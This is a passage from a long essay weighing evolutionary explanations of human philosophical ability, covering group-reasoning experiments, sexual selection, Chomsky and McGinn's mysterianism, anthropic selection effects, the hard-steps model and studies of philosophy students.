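The best-known experiments use Wason's four-card puzzle. Massolo and Traversi's *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025) reports that David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that about 9 per cent of people solved it alone but 75 per cent of groups did. A group is more likely than one person to include someone who already knows the answer, but that explains only part of the difference. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle, a random group of five will include at least one of them only 38 per cent of the time, so the groups must have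 been doing more than copying their best member.

Later results are less dramatic. In *The effect of diversity on group decision-making*, Karadzhov, Vlachos and Stafford (2024) analysed 500 online groups of two to five people. Members answered a problem alone, discussed it by typing, and then answered again. The share of people with a fully correct answer rose from 11 to 33 per cent. In 44 per cent of the groups where somebody ended up with the right answer, nobody had started with it. Mercier had written that one member with the correct answer to a problem of this kind nearly always convinces the rest. But when exactly one person had started with the right answer, that person convinced at least one other member in only about a third of the discussions.

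Most of the online participants were strangers doing paid work, and they may not have cared much about the answer. Among the 18 groups of volunteers from a psychology department, correct answers rose from 19 to 57 per cent. Groups also improved more when their members had started with a wider range of answers. Once Karadzhov and colleagues accounted for that range, group size made no further difference. This fits Mercier and Sperber's claim that people examine arguments most carefully when they disagree with the conclusion.

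Chess is a harder test, because it can take a lot of analysis to show that a move is best. In *DeliChess*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) had 107 small groups choose among five moves in each of three puzzles. The best move scored 1 point, the second best 0.8, and so on. Discussion raised the average score by 0.07, or about a third of one place in the ranking. The gain was largest in puzzles where a player could win a piece or force checkmate, probably the easiest solutions to demonstrate to someone else. But scores varied so much that this pattern may be due to chance. Neither set of online experiments had a comparison group who reconsidered the same problems alone, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

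### Rejecting your own argument

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people judge their own arguments more gently by tricking them into judging their own as if they were someone else's. They gave 237 people five logic problems and asked them to choose an answer to each and explain it. Then they showed the problems again, each with a reminder of the participant's answer and a different answer and explanation from "another participant". On one problem they switched the two, telling the participant that she had given an answer she hadn't and presenting her real answer and explanation as the other person's.

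About half the participants later said they had noticed. Of those who hadn't, 56 per cent rejected their own argument. This figure is weak evidence by itself, because people might just have stuck with whatever they thought they had said before. The stronger evidence is that they rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41 per cent of their arguments for right ones.

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave quick, intuitive answers. When they then had to give arguments for these answers, only 14 per cent changed their answer to the problem that would later be switched, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. But when they mistook the same arguments for someone else's, they rejected 69 per cent of those for wrong answers and 43 per cent of those for right ones.

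Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the research, points out that people who noticed the trick tended to have done well on the problems, and that the main results exclude them. Inattention could explain why the others missed the switch, but it's harder to see why inattentive people would judge an argument better when they saw it again under another name. Still, the results may not apply to the best reasoners, who are presumably the most like philosophers.

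### Outside Western universities

If people evolved to reason in this way, they should do so everywhere. In a Japanese experiment with Wason's cards, people working alone got 20 per cent of answers right, while those working in groups got 63 per cent right. Castelain, Girotto and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence for benefits of argumentation in a Mayan indigenous population*, found the same kind of improvement among indigenous Maya in Guatemala. These people favoured their own side when they reasoned alone, but arguments for the correct answer were more likely to convince them than arguments for a wrong one. Castelain, Bernard and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of power and reason on young Maya children's endorsement of testimony*, found that Maya children aged four to six preferred to believe a speaker who gave a strong argument, even though Maya parents are said to rely more on authority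 than on reasoning with their children.

Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, asked 239 students in Argentina, some alone and some in groups, whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. Groups averaged 6.07 correct answers and individuals 5.70. But on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, individuals were right 61 per cent of the time and groups half the time, which is no better than guessing. In one of these arguments, the premises are that no writer is an actress and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion is that some writers are not famous women. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Everyone in a group already believes it, so nobody has much reason to look for the mistake.

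Massolo and Traversi then used arguments about abortion, which Argentina had legalised in 2020 after a fierce debate. Groups again did better than individuals, getting 77 per cent of answers right rather than 67. With neutral subjects, groups' decisions had been best described by the rule that a group got the answer right if at least one member had, although groups with only one such member were right just 27 per cent of the time. With abortion, groups mostly followed the majority. Since 92 per cent of the students supported legal abortion, few groups can have had a real argument about it. But many philosophical questions are more like abortion than Wason's cards, because people care about the conclusion and nobody can easily prove the others wrong.

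### Talking to attract a mate

Verbal skill could also have spread through *sexual selection*, which favours traits that help an animal get mates. In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that language, humour and art evolved partly in this way, like the peacock's tail. Most people know tens of thousands of words, far more than they need for practical purposes. Miller thinks a large vocabulary and a quick wit are attractive because they are hard to fake. The brain depends on so many genes that clever talk is a sign of having few harmful mutations. On this view, philosophy is an unusually demanding way of showing off.

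Some evidence supports Miller. In 2011 he and Gil Greengross reported a study in which 400 students wrote captions for cartoons. Students with higher verbal intelligence wrote funnier captions, and funnier students said they had had more sexual partners. Daniel Smith and colleagues found in 2017 that skilled storytellers among the Agta, a foraging people in the Philippines, had on average about half a child more than other people. But the Agta also preferred to live with good storytellers, who may have had more surviving children because their neighbours helped them.

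Other evidence is less favourable. In 2021 Julie Driebe and colleagues showed women videos of men whose intelligence had been tested. The women could tell to some extent which men were more intelligent, but they didn't find those men more attractive. Williamson may therefore be right that skill in debate probably did little to attract mates in the Stone Age. Another difficulty is that men and women have similar vocabularies, whereas peacocks have much larger tails than peahens. Miller replies that both sexes are choosy when both invest heavily in their children.

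A bigger problem for sexual selection is that people start arguing so young. Animals usually grow their sexual ornaments as they approach maturity, but Mercier notes that children argue from about age two. By three, they are more likely to believe someone who says "The dog went this way because I've seen him go in this direction" than someone who gives the circular reason that the dog went this way because he went this way. Arguing is useful to children long before it could attract a mate, so sexual selection may have exaggerated the skill but probably didn't create it.

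Even if Miller is right, his theory gives little reason to expect philosophers to find the truth. A suitor needs to be impressive, and Miller suspected that entertaining beliefs often do better in courtship than accurate ones. One of Dai's readers mentioned a version in which sexual selection favoured both manipulating people and resisting manipulation, but couldn't think of a way to test it. The part about resistance is more promising, because a person choosing a mate can lose a great deal by believing a liar.

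### Better critics than builders

If philosophy grew out of arguing, philosophers should be better at finding faults in theories than at inventing good ones. The history of philosophy roughly fits this. Counterexamples such as the stopped clock have been more persuasive than any theory of knowledge that philosophers have offered instead.

Experiments also give this view some support. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared groups and individuals at working out a general rule from evidence. Groups did as well as the best individuals at rejecting implausible hypotheses, but only as well as the second best at finding the correct one. Groups also came up with hypotheses that no member had proposed alone, but very few of these were right. In a second experiment, with more time and evidence, groups matched the best individuals at both tasks, so they may not always fall short at finding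 the correct hypothesis.

Mercier says that when students solve a problem together, discussion mostly spreads and combines ideas they already have. They may find a solution that none of them would have found alone, but only if someone has already given them the concepts they need. The letters between Pascal and Fermat fit this account. Their criticism of each other explains how they knew they were right, but not how either first thought of valuing a game by the rounds still to be played.

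To explain where new philosophical ideas come from, we probably need something like Pinker's account of metaphor. The two forms of the side-effect explanation therefore work better together. Metaphor and other borrowed ways of thinking supply new ideas, most of them bad, and argument eliminates some of the bad ones.

### Whether persuasion favours truth

The prediction that debate works better than solitary thought fits philosophy's record less well. Philosophers have argued with each other for about 2,500 years, usually from opposing positions. If people objectively judge arguments they disagree with, we would expect philosophers to agree more about free will by now.

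Mercier and Sperber face a version of this problem themselves. In their 2019 reply to critics, they accept that their theory predicts that wrong theories will gradually disappear as scientists criticise them, and they hope their own theory will win for that reason. But the view they oppose, that reason is mainly for improving one's own beliefs, goes back to ancient Greece, and they admit that they have no worked-out explanation for its success. They suspect that people are good at arguing but bad at thinking about argument in the abstract, which seems close to being bad at philosophy.

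An older worry is that selection for persuasion should make people good at winning arguments, as lawyers are, but not good at philosophy, because a speaker benefits from being believed whether or not what he says is true. Mercier and Sperber reply that listeners evolved too. Listeners who accepted bad arguments lost food, allies and sometimes their lives, so speakers had to offer better arguments, which are often easiest to find for claims that are true.

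This answer works well for claims about subway lines, but it is weaker when listeners can't easily discover that someone has misled them. People have consulted astrologers for more than two thousand years, although it was presumably in their interest not to pay for bad advice. In the example about meals, listeners gained 2.5 meals per claim by checking because each mistake would have lost them ten. If the claims had been about whether time flows, believing a false one would have done them no harm, and selection would not have favored checking.

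Listeners might still apply the habits they learned from practical arguments, checking whether the premises fit what they already believe and whether the conclusion follows. This can catch a contradiction, but if the listener and speaker share a mistaken belief, an argument that relies on it will seem good to both of them. If they share too few beliefs, the speaker has no shared premise to argue from. This could explain why debate gets stuck on the big questions, where philosophers can nearly always reject a premise. In Wason's card task, by contrast, everybody accepts the rule and can see what turning over the 7 might reveal.

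People may also not want to find the truth. Mercier says that dialogue works only if the participants share some incentives, even if the only one they share is that everyone benefits from accurate beliefs. But competition isn't always harmful. Massolo and colleagues cite evidence that competing members of a group also do better on Wason's task than people working alone. A philosopher who wants to humiliate a rival still has to find a real mistake if the audience can recognise one.

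### Philosophers who worked alone

Descartes and Kant both thought that people reason best alone, and both did much of their best work that way. Kant published very little in the ten years before the *Critique of Pure Reason*. According to Mercier, solitary reasoning usually fails to correct a mistaken intuition, and the best reasoners are sometimes the most biased, perhaps because they are good at finding arguments for what they already think.

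One reply is that solitary philosophers are arguing with imaginary opponents. Kant had read Hume, and much of the *Critique* answers him. Mercier reports that students who have spent a long time arguing with others write more balanced essays and anticipate more objections, so people can learn to do some of a critic's work themselves. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, the psychologist Jonathan Evans (2011) argues that even if reasoning evolved for argument, people have since used it to reflect and to make important decisions. Solitary philosophy would then be an exaptation, a use of reasoning other than the one it evolved for.

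The logician Gottlob Frege is a good test case. He spent more than twenty years trying to show that arithmetic is a branch of logic, with few readers and little useful criticism. In 1893 he wrote that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over his fifth axiom, but he kept the axiom. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system contained a contradiction. The system allows a class of all classes that are not members of themselves, and that class is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. The contradiction came from the fifth axiom, and Frege admitted the problem within a week.

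Frege behaved much as Mercier and Sperber would predict. He was not critical enough of his own theory and quickly accepted a good argument against it from someone else. But Russell, working alone, had found the contradiction a year earlier, and it was as much a problem for his own theory as for Frege's.

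## The view that philosophical ability was rare luck

On Dai's third explanation, humans are a lucky exception. Most intelligent species would be good at hunting, building and outwitting each other but would make no progress on questions like what a probability is. By contrast, if talking, arguing and borrowing metaphors are enough to produce philosophy, other intelligent species that do these things should usually produce philosophers too.

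Philosophical ability more plausibly came with some useful trait than from a freak mutation, since chance alone is very unlikely to build a complex ability. The luck would be that the same trait would not have brought the ability to most other species. Perhaps a brain could handle language in a hundred ways, all equally good for gossip and for planning a hunt, and only one of them also helps with thinking about infinity. Someone who accepts the side-effect explanation could agree with this, but the luck explanation adds that if evolution produced intelligent species again and again, very few of them could do philosophy.

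### Chomsky on what minds can reach

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce was struck by how few guesses scientists need to find a good theory, given how many theories would fit their observations. He concluded that the human mind is naturally adapted to imagine correct theories of some kinds. The linguist Noam Chomsky agrees that people are born inclined towards certain kinds of theory, but he doesn't think natural selection inclined them towards the true ones. In an interview, *Biophysical limitations on understanding* (2012), he says Peirce wrongly assumed that we are "basically angels by natural selection". Our ancestors never had to solve problems in physics, so selection could not have fitted their minds to do so. In lectures published in 1988, Chomsky called it largely a lucky accident that human ideas partly match the truth about the world.

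Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues that any mind with abilities must also have limits. The genes that make an embryo grow arms and legs also stop it from growing wings, and he expects genes to enable and limit thinking in the same way. Rats can't learn a maze whose correct turns depend on prime numbers, however long they train, because they have no concept of primes. Chomsky calls a question a "problem" for a species that can answer it and a "mystery" for one that can't. The same question can be a mystery for rats and a problem for humans, and some other creature might find our mysteries easy.

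The physicist David Deutsch thinks progress became unbounded once people learned to look for better explanations. Chomsky replies that something can be infinite and still leave things out, just as English has infinitely many sentences but no Greek ones.

This shows that people could keep making discoveries forever and still miss some truths, but it doesn't show that they will. Chomsky's account of Isaac Newton suggests that our natural ways of thinking limit us less than Chomsky believes. Newton and his contemporaries thought it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, because they could only make sense of forces that act by contact. Physicists never made gravity intelligible by that standard. They settled for making their theories intelligible instead, which Chomsky sees as a lowering of their goals. But they still found out how the planets move by trusting mathematics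 and observation over a strong intuition. Where people can check their theories, they don't need to be lucky enough to have true intuitions.

### McGinn on why philosophy is hard

The philosopher Colin McGinn applied Chomsky's idea to philosophy. In *The Problem of Philosophy*, McGinn (1994) compares our mental abilities with our physical ones. People learn to walk easily, can swim if they practise, and can't fly at all. Similarly, children learn a language easily and students learn physics with effort, but perhaps nobody can solve certain philosophical problems, such as consciousness, free will and the self, because human minds have the wrong structure for them. A creature with a different sort of mind might find consciousness easy to explain but struggle to understand how the planets move.

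Critics call this view "mysterianism", though McGinn (2014), in *Mysterianism Revisited*, says that neither he nor Chomsky meant anything mystical by it. He presents it as a hypothesis that explains why philosophers make little progress over many generations, feel that they lack the concepts they need, and keep returning to the same few unsatisfactory answers. For example, they can reduce free will to something simpler (such as acting on one's own desires), accept it as a basic fact with no explanation, credit it to something magical, or deny that it exists. McGinn thinks people keep returning to these answers because they can't grasp the correct theory.

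McGinn also suggests why we can understand some subjects and not others. A speaker can build endlessly many sentences from a stock of separate words, and Chomsky had speculated that our grasp of numbers is a by-product of this ability. McGinn adds the sense of space we get from vision. He thinks the two together let us understand anything made of parts that combine according to laws, which includes arithmetic, geometry, physics and much of biology. But a pain doesn't seem to be made of brain cells the way a sentence is made of words. In his view, we can understand a subject only if there is a "more or less fortuitous match" between it and what language and the senses deal with.

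McGinn criticises people who call philosophical knowledge a by-product of human intelligence without explaining how one ability led to the other. The criticism is fair, and his own account does better. It even fits Dai's main example, since Fermat counted outcomes by combining separate parts according to a rule.

McGinn's account fits modern physics less well. Two particles can be entangled, which means that their joint state can't be built up from a separate state for each particle. Yet physicists have an extremely accurate theory of entanglement. McGinn could answer that they can calculate with this theory but don't really understand it, and some physicists would agree. But then philosophers might also find a true theory of consciousness, even if it never felt intelligible to them.

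The comparison with flying has a similar weakness, because people did eventually fly, in aeroplanes. Chomsky himself mentions that we can sometimes match the navigation of ants and bees with instruments. Writing, algebra and formal logic help thought in a similar way, so we can't infer that people will never discover something just because the unaided mind finds it unnatural.

Long failure to solve a problem is also weaker evidence for McGinn's hypothesis than it looks. In 1650, the problem of points showed most of McGinn's signs, and mathematicians had been stuck on it for more than 150 years. Pascal and Fermat then solved it within a few months. Philosophers have failed to solve the problem of free will for well over ten times as long, so McGinn's hypothesis is more plausible there, but people working on a problem can't tell whether it is a mystery or just needs one good idea.

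### Whether uneven success points to luck

McGinn mainly explains why philosophers fail, whereas Dai wanted to know why they ever succeed. But if luck determines which subjects suit our minds, people should do well on some questions and badly on others, and they do. This is a problem for the view that nearly all intelligent minds have a general talent for philosophy. Its supporters have to say that free will is a much harder question than probability for any mind.

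The side-effect explanation also predicts an uneven record, and it is more specific about where people should succeed. If people reuse practical abilities, they should do best on questions close to practical life and on questions whose answers they can check. Suppose people could check their answers to five of ten great questions, and had answered exactly five of the ten. If checking made no difference, the chance that these were the five they could check would be 1 in 252. The real record is messier, but it shows the same tendency, as the contrast between probability and free will illustrates.

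This pattern may be misleading, because people may only say that a question has checkable answers once somebody has found out how to answer it. Even so, uneven success, if anything, slightly favours the side-effect explanation over luck.

### Only philosophers can ask

The luck explanation has a more basic problem. If only one intelligent species in a million can do philosophy, ours had only a one-in-a-million chance of being able to. We would normally reject an explanation that made the facts so improbable.

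The usual defence appeals to an *observation selection effect*, in which only certain kinds of observer could have made the observation. Everyone at a party for lottery winners has won the lottery, however bad the odds were. Similarly, any species that wonders why it can do philosophy will find that it can, whether the ability is common or extremely rare. One of Dai's readers thought this might be the whole answer to his puzzle.

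Whether the defence works depends on how we count observers. Suppose the universe contains ten million intelligent species with equal populations, and you start out thinking two hypotheses equally likely. On the first, philosophers arise in one of every ten species, so a million species have them. On the second, they arise in one of every million, so ten species have them. You then take into account that your own species has philosophers.

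If you think of yourself as a random member of all intelligent species, your chance of finding that your species has philosophers was 1/10 on the first hypothesis and 1/1,000,000 on the second, so this evidence favours the first by 100,000 to 1. If you think of yourself as a random member of only the species with philosophers, you were certain to find this on either hypothesis, so the evidence favours neither.

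Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, explain the principle behind both calculations. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Shulman and Bostrom credit the assumption to the physicist Brandon Carter, and to the philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom, who developed it. People who accept the principle can still disagree about which reference class to use.

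The argument for a narrow class is that only a creature capable of philosophy could be weighing this evidence. The argument for a wide class is that an intelligent creature could easily exist without ever wondering about such things, so you learn something from the fact that you do. If you narrowed the class each time you discovered something about yourself, you would never learn anything from your discoveries.

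Shulman and Bostrom's example of echolocation shows why it matters who counts as an observer. Suppose echolocation exists on either 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets like ours. Observers can exist without it, so finding it on Earth favours 100 per cent by 100 to 1. If intelligent observers can also exist without philosophy, then finding philosophical ability here is likewise evidence that it is common, but if only philosophers count as observers, finding it here is no evidence of that.

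Under a rival principle, the *self-indication assumption*, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Ken Olum and Dennis Dieks, among others, have defended it. In the example, a million species are like yours on the first hypothesis and only ten on the second, so the first is again 100,000 times as likely, this time regardless of which reference class you choose.

Shulman and Bostrom use an imagined coin toss to show how the two principles can give different answers. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. If the reference class includes everyone God creates, the self-sampling assumption makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms on heads but only 1 per cent would be on tails. Under the self-indication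 assumption, tails was 100 times as likely as heads before you saw your room number, because it meant more people. Seeing the number cancels this out, so heads and tails are now equally likely. The self-indication assumption is closely related to the view that the woman who wakes once on heads and twice on tails should give heads a probability of one third.

The self-indication assumption has extraordinary consequences. Suppose you compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them. Even if all your other evidence favoured the second by a trillion trillion to one, the assumption implies that you should bet ten billion dollars against a cent on the first. It also implies that if you give any nonzero probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like you, you must be certain that they exist. Some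 defenders accept these results, but many people see them as a reason to reject the principle.

The luck explanation therefore works only if we accept the self-sampling assumption with a narrow reference class and reject the self-indication assumption. It also requires a universe with a great many intelligent species. If there had been only a thousand, the chance that any of them would have philosophers would be nearly 100 per cent on the first hypothesis and about one in a thousand on the second. The existence of philosophers would then favour the first by about 1,000 to 1. Leslie illustrated the underlying point with a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. He could attribute his survival to chance only if there had been an enormous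 number of such executions.

### How much ability the question takes

Even if we accept all these assumptions, the selection effect explains only the small amount of ability a species needs to ask the question. Wallace needed a theory of evolution and some curiosity to ask why people could think about infinity, but he didn't need to be good at thinking about infinity. Dai's version requires a little more ability, since a species must make some philosophical progress before anyone can be puzzled by it.

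Suppose we could score each species' philosophical ability from 0 to 100, and that a species needs a score of 10 to ask Dai's question. Suppose also that species become ten times rarer with each additional ten points. Then 90 per cent of the species that can ask the question will score between 10 and 20, and only one in a thousand will score 40 or more. If humans score 12, the selection effect explains our ability very well. If we score 40, it explains only the first ten points, and the rest is a one-in-a-thousand coincidence.

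Nobody knows how to measure how good humans are at philosophy, but there is a reason to expect that we are not very good at it. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because our ancestors started one soon after they became able to. Similarly, a species that slowly became more capable might begin asking philosophical questions when it could barely cope with them. Our record on free will is roughly what we would expect from such a species.

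Only a species with some philosophical ability could be puzzled by having it, but it could be puzzled without having worked out expected utility or the universal prior. So this selection effect didn't guarantee that humans would make this progress on probability. That progress may not have required much more inborn talent, though, since people could check these results and build on them. The selection effect can therefore explain a weak ability, and any ability beyond that needs one of the other explanations or some further luck.

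### Whether intelligence itself was unlikely

Most research on selection effects and evolution is about intelligence, which is different from philosophical ability. Intelligence might be common in the universe while philosophical ability is rare. Or intelligence might be extremely rare but nearly always come with philosophical ability, in which case we would be lucky to be intelligent at all.

Shulman and Bostrom assess the argument that engineers can probably create human-level intelligence because evolution produced it blindly. They object that every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, however unlikely this was. But this selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among that species' own ancestors. If similar abilities also evolved in other lineages, that is evidence that they aren't so hard to evolve.

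Crows are better evidence here than chimpanzees, which inherited much of their intelligence from ancestors they share with us. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and one called Betty bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. (In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues reported that crows of her species often bend their twigs anyway, so she may not have come up with the idea on the spot.) The last ancestor we shared with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems and good memories, and make some use of tools.

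Shulman and Bostrom point out several gaps in this evidence:

- Crow and octopus brains may work in ways that evolution could not easily have built up to a human level, much as a chess program can't easily become good at anything else.
- All these animals inherited nerve cells from the same ancestor, so the evolution of nerve cells may still have been a piece of extraordinary luck.
- None of them has reached human-level intelligence, and there may be a very difficult step between a crow's abilities and ours.

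Earth has no second species with human-level intelligence, but humans may be partly responsible for that. In *Human Contingency*, McGinn treats the extinction of every other human-like species as a sign that large-brained, two-legged species were unlikely to survive, and that we were lucky to. Shulman and Bostrom suggest instead that the first species to become this intelligent tends to take over the available territory and resources, which prevents a second from appearing. If modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction, which is disputed, then their disappearance is weak evidence about how often such intelligence evolves.

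Some scientists think that something like us was always likely. In *The evolution of life on Earth 'almost predictably' led to human intelligence*, the neuroscientist Nikolay Kukushkin tells Lanese that the crucial event was the appearance of complex cells, which could swallow other organisms whole. This began an arms race between predators and prey that led to larger bodies, then to brains, and eventually to us. It's a reasonable account of why brains evolved, but most animals with brains have been in the same arms race for hundreds of millions of years without becoming anything like human. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth have no general intelligence, and that brains grew larger in certain groups of mammals, not in animals generally. This shows that a lineage can do very well without intelligence, but not that intelligence is hard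 to evolve.

### The dispute over hard steps

Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution shows that intelligence is rare. The Sun will shine steadily for about ten billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter saw no reason why the time evolution usually needs to produce intelligent observers should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. So it is probably much longer, in which case most planets run out of time and only the lucky ones have observers.

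On this view, our ancestors had to pass one or more *hard steps*, each of which would usually take longer than the time available. Carter suggested the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development" as candidates. Other researchers have added the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and multicellular animals.

The economist Robin Hanson explained the mathematics with an example about locks. People have one hour to open five locks by trying combinations at random. The easiest lock takes about half a minute on average and the hardest takes 100 hours, and we count only the people who open all five in time. In these successful attempts, the hard locks all take about equally long, around a quarter of an hour each, because anyone who spent longer on one of them usually failed. About the same amount of time is left over at the end.

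We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from the time the Earth has left. The chance of completing n hard steps within a given time is roughly proportional to that time raised to the power n. Later estimates suggest that the Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years, so about four fifths of its habitable time has gone. If there were seven hard steps, about 21 per cent (0.8 to the power of 7) of the planets that completed them all would have done so this early. With twenty steps, about 1 per cent would have. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there can't have been many hard steps, and that at most one is likely to have happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

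Mills, Macalady and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025) that there may have been no hard steps. Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed, and they reply that geologists know of several. For example, people need at least half as much oxygen as the air contains today, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. On this view, humans may have evolved fairly quickly once conditions on Earth allowed it.

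When an evolutionary step seems to have happened only once, researchers usually infer that it was hard. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations. The step may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out without a trace. For instance, algae and plants descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long believed that this had happened only once. They then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have known about them. Alternatively, the first lineage to take the step may have prevented others from doing so by using up the opportunities or changing the environment.

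In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any particular step might have happened only once conditions were right. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the major steps just happened to come at similar intervals, and if those intervals were also about as long as the time the Earth has left. He also asks why we see no sign of other civilisations if none of the steps was improbable.

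The point about similar intervals is weaker than it seems. By Mills and colleagues' figures, the longest gap between the five most popular candidates for hard steps is only two or three times as long as the shortest. Hard steps happen at random times, and four random gaps would be this similar only about one time in ten. Hanson's question about other civilisations is harder to answer, but Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. They claim only to have found an alternative that scientists can test by looking for signs of life on other planets.

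Neither side's case is much evidence about philosophical ability. If that ability was a hard step, it was probably the only one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This rules out a long series of lucky breaks, but one could still have occurred. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats symbolic language as a bottleneck of this kind, and philosophy presumably depends on language. But then luck would explain language, and philosophy might have followed easily from it.

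Philosophical ability could also have been lucky in a way that didn't affect when it evolved. Hanson distinguishes hard steps, which evolution can keep attempting for billions of years, from "try-once" steps, in which a lineage falls into one state or another and stays there. If the first kind of brain that could handle language happened to suit philosophy, and most other kinds would not have, our ancestors had only one attempt and it succeeded immediately. We can't tell from the dates whether the odds were one in ten or one in a million. Chomsky, in *What kind of creatures are we*, agrees with the biologist Richard Lewontin that the evidence about how human cognition evolved is not available. If they are right, that also counts against Chomsky's own view, because nobody could know that the match between our minds and the truth was an accident.

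## What evidence could tell the explanations apart

Even if nobody can find out how human thinking evolved, we can ask what each explanation predicts about minds that exist now or that people could build.

| | Near-universal | Side-effect | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other evolved species | Any species about as intelligent as humans could make philosophical progress | Species with the practical skills that philosophy reuses could; others might not | Almost none could, even if they talked and argued as much as we do |
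| Differences between people | Philosophical skill goes with general reasoning ability | It goes most closely with particular skills, such as judging arguments | No clear prediction |
| Minds not made by evolution | Most strong reasoners could do philosophy without ever meeting ours | It depends on whether their training gave them those skills | Almost none could, unless they copied humans |

Other species would be the best test of the three explanations, but crows and chimpanzees don't help because none of the explanations predicts that they would do philosophy.

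Finding another species that does philosophy might not tell us much about which explanation is right. Suppose explorers found creatures on another planet who hunted in groups, talked, argued about who should get the meat, and had a theory of probability. This would be strong evidence against luck, but we still wouldn't know whether they could do philosophy because they are intelligent, as the near-universal explanation holds, or because they have the practical skills that philosophy reuses, as the side-effect explanation holds.

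To tell the near-universal explanation from the side-effect explanation, we would need a mind that is highly intelligent but lacks one of the practical skills. Suppose some octopuses evolved into good engineers while still living alone, and never had to persuade anyone or decide whom to believe. If nearly all intelligent minds can do philosophy, these octopuses could work out what a probability is. If human philosophy grew out of arguing, they should be much worse at it than we are. If it grew out of metaphors about space and force, they should manage quite well, since engineers have to understand both. So the side-effect explanation makes a definite prediction only once we specify which practical ability was responsible. If that ability is general intelligence, the two explanations predict the same thing in every case.

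Differences between people are easier to study but harder to interpret. If a lucky change in some ancestor's brain made philosophy possible, everyone alive has inherited it, so it can't explain why some people are better at philosophy than others. Abilities that go together in people may also occur separately in other minds. Children who are good at arithmetic are usually good at reading too, but a pocket calculator can do arithmetic without being able to read.

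### Philosophers and other people

Psychologists test how reflective people are with questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but many people say 100. In a 2010 study of more than 4,000 people, Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that those with training in philosophy did better on questions like this than other people with the same level of education. Byrd reports in *New Talk* that a later study, which followed a plan registered in advance, found the same for people with a PhD in philosophy.

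Livengood and colleagues couldn't tell whether philosophy makes people reflective or reflective people choose philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, found no good evidence that studying philosophy was the cause. They also found that students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course already scored far above the general population, a difference that a week of lectures is unlikely to explain.

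A year later, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) had much better data. *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* used the records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. The students had filled in surveys at the start of their first year and the end of their last. This let the researchers compare philosophy students with others who had done equally well on the SAT, the test many Americans take before college.

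After this adjustment, philosophy students averaged 573 out of 800 on the verbal part of the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, and other students averaged 540. On the LSAT, a law school admissions test that consists mostly of logic, philosophy students averaged 157 out of 180 and other students averaged 155. Philosophy ranked first of 57 subjects on the LSAT and the verbal part of the GRE, but 30th on the mathematical part of the GRE. Philosophy students also described themselves as somewhat more curious, rigorous and open-minded than other students did, after adjusting for how they had described themselves as freshmen.

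This is better evidence than anyone had before that studying philosophy improves reasoning, but self-selection could still explain some of it. The SAT has no section on logical reasoning, so philosophy students may have started out better at logic in ways their SAT scores didn't measure. Prinzing and Vazquez also considered whether only the best philosophy students go on to take the GRE and LSAT. They found no sign of this, since high SAT scores predicted taking the later tests about equally well in philosophy and in other subjects. Ruling out self-selection completely would require assigning students to degrees at random, which few students would accept.

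A student whose verbal SAT score was one standard deviation higher had 57 per cent greater odds of majoring in philosophy, while a higher mathematics score made no significant difference. If philosophical ability were just general reasoning ability, we would expect some link with mathematics too. The results fit better with the idea that philosophy grew out of talking and arguing.

But people who are good at mathematics can also choose physics, economics or engineering, so fewer of them may study philosophy, even if they would be good at it. A philosophy degree is also a poor measure of philosophical ability. Pascal and Fermat would probably have majored in mathematics, and a study like this one would have counted them as non-philosophers.

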